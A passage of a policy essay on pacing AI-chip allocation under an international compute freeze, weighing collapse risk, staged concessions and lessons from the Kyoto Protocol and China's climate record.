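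AI chips resemble such territory because they strengthen whoever receives them. A smooth chip schedule would probably be manageable if more chips always produced slightly more power. But if some level of computing capacity let a country automate AI research or disable its rival's defences, one small addition could cause a very large shift in power. Governments would need to keep the schedule below any such level, and they may not know where it is.

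### Slow schedules and the risk of collapse

A slower schedule makes each year's change easier to accept but leaves more years in which the agreement could collapse. If the risk of collapse is a constant 5 per cent a year, a 20-year schedule is less than half as likely to be completed as a five-year one. To be equally likely to be completed, the 20-year schedule would need a yearly risk of about 1.3 per cent. Smaller yearly changes might reduce the risk that far, but it also depends on elections, spying scandals and wars unrelated to the schedule.

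This comparison depends on how long the freeze must last. If the freeze would end after ten years, a 20-year schedule would leave latecomers only halfway to their promised shares. If it had to last 30 years, the agreement would face 30 years of risk under any schedule, and a slower one would have the advantage of smaller changes. MIRI's long halt could therefore accommodate slow convergence more easily than the much shorter timetable in *AI 2040*.

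The timing of each side's concessions also affects trust. If a latecomer accepted inspections at once in return for chips in year 15, it would bear most of the risk that the leader broke its word, while a leader that gave up chips at once in return for later inspections would bear the opposite risk. The parties could instead exchange concessions in yearly instalments, so that neither had much to lose if the other stopped. The Multilateral Fund did this with China, paying for factory closures in stages as inspectors confirmed them.

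Cooperation on AI may improve less with time than cooperation on climate change did. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage becomes visible and countries deal with each other repeatedly. Advanced AI may give no comparable warning, and the reward for breaking an agreement is much larger. That counts against a schedule that relies on governments becoming more cooperative over 20 years. But serious accidents with existing systems could change opinion before anyone built superintelligence, so the argument is stronger for a sudden danger than for a gradual one.

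### What writers on AI take from Kyoto

Direct comparisons between the climate record and a possible AI agreement are still rare. Perlo, a researcher who compared the international AI summits with the climate conferences, considers China's exemption from Kyoto's targets a warning to both the United States and China. He argues that Kyoto's negotiators were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify. This is a useful caution for an AI agreement, but he overstates Kyoto's failure when he writes that many countries missed their targets. Shishlov and colleagues found that credits covered every shortfall among the countries that stayed in the protocol.

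Perlo also sees two limits to the comparison. The argument over China's developing-country status never involved security fears as intense as those about AI, and only a few countries control the most advanced computing power. He thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely to be as major in AI as they are in emissions.

That concentration makes agreement simpler, because the United States and China could settle most of the limits between themselves. But it also makes special terms for latecomers more dangerous to the United States. Most of the countries that Kyoto exempted posed no military threat to it, whereas the latecomer best able to use an AI allowance is China, its main rival. A generous allowance for Kenya or Peru would largely avoid Powell's problem, so negotiators could let small holders grow much faster than China without alarming the United States.

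*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners were mostly wrong to treat China as an obstacle. China refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The essay identifies similar assumptions about China in debates over AI.

China's change shows that a country's initial attitude to a treaty can be a poor guide to its later conduct. It is weaker evidence that China would respect an AI cap, because the change came largely from an industry in which cutting emissions was profitable. Building solar panels brought China exports and cleaner air, while a country that held back its best AI would give up income and military strength.
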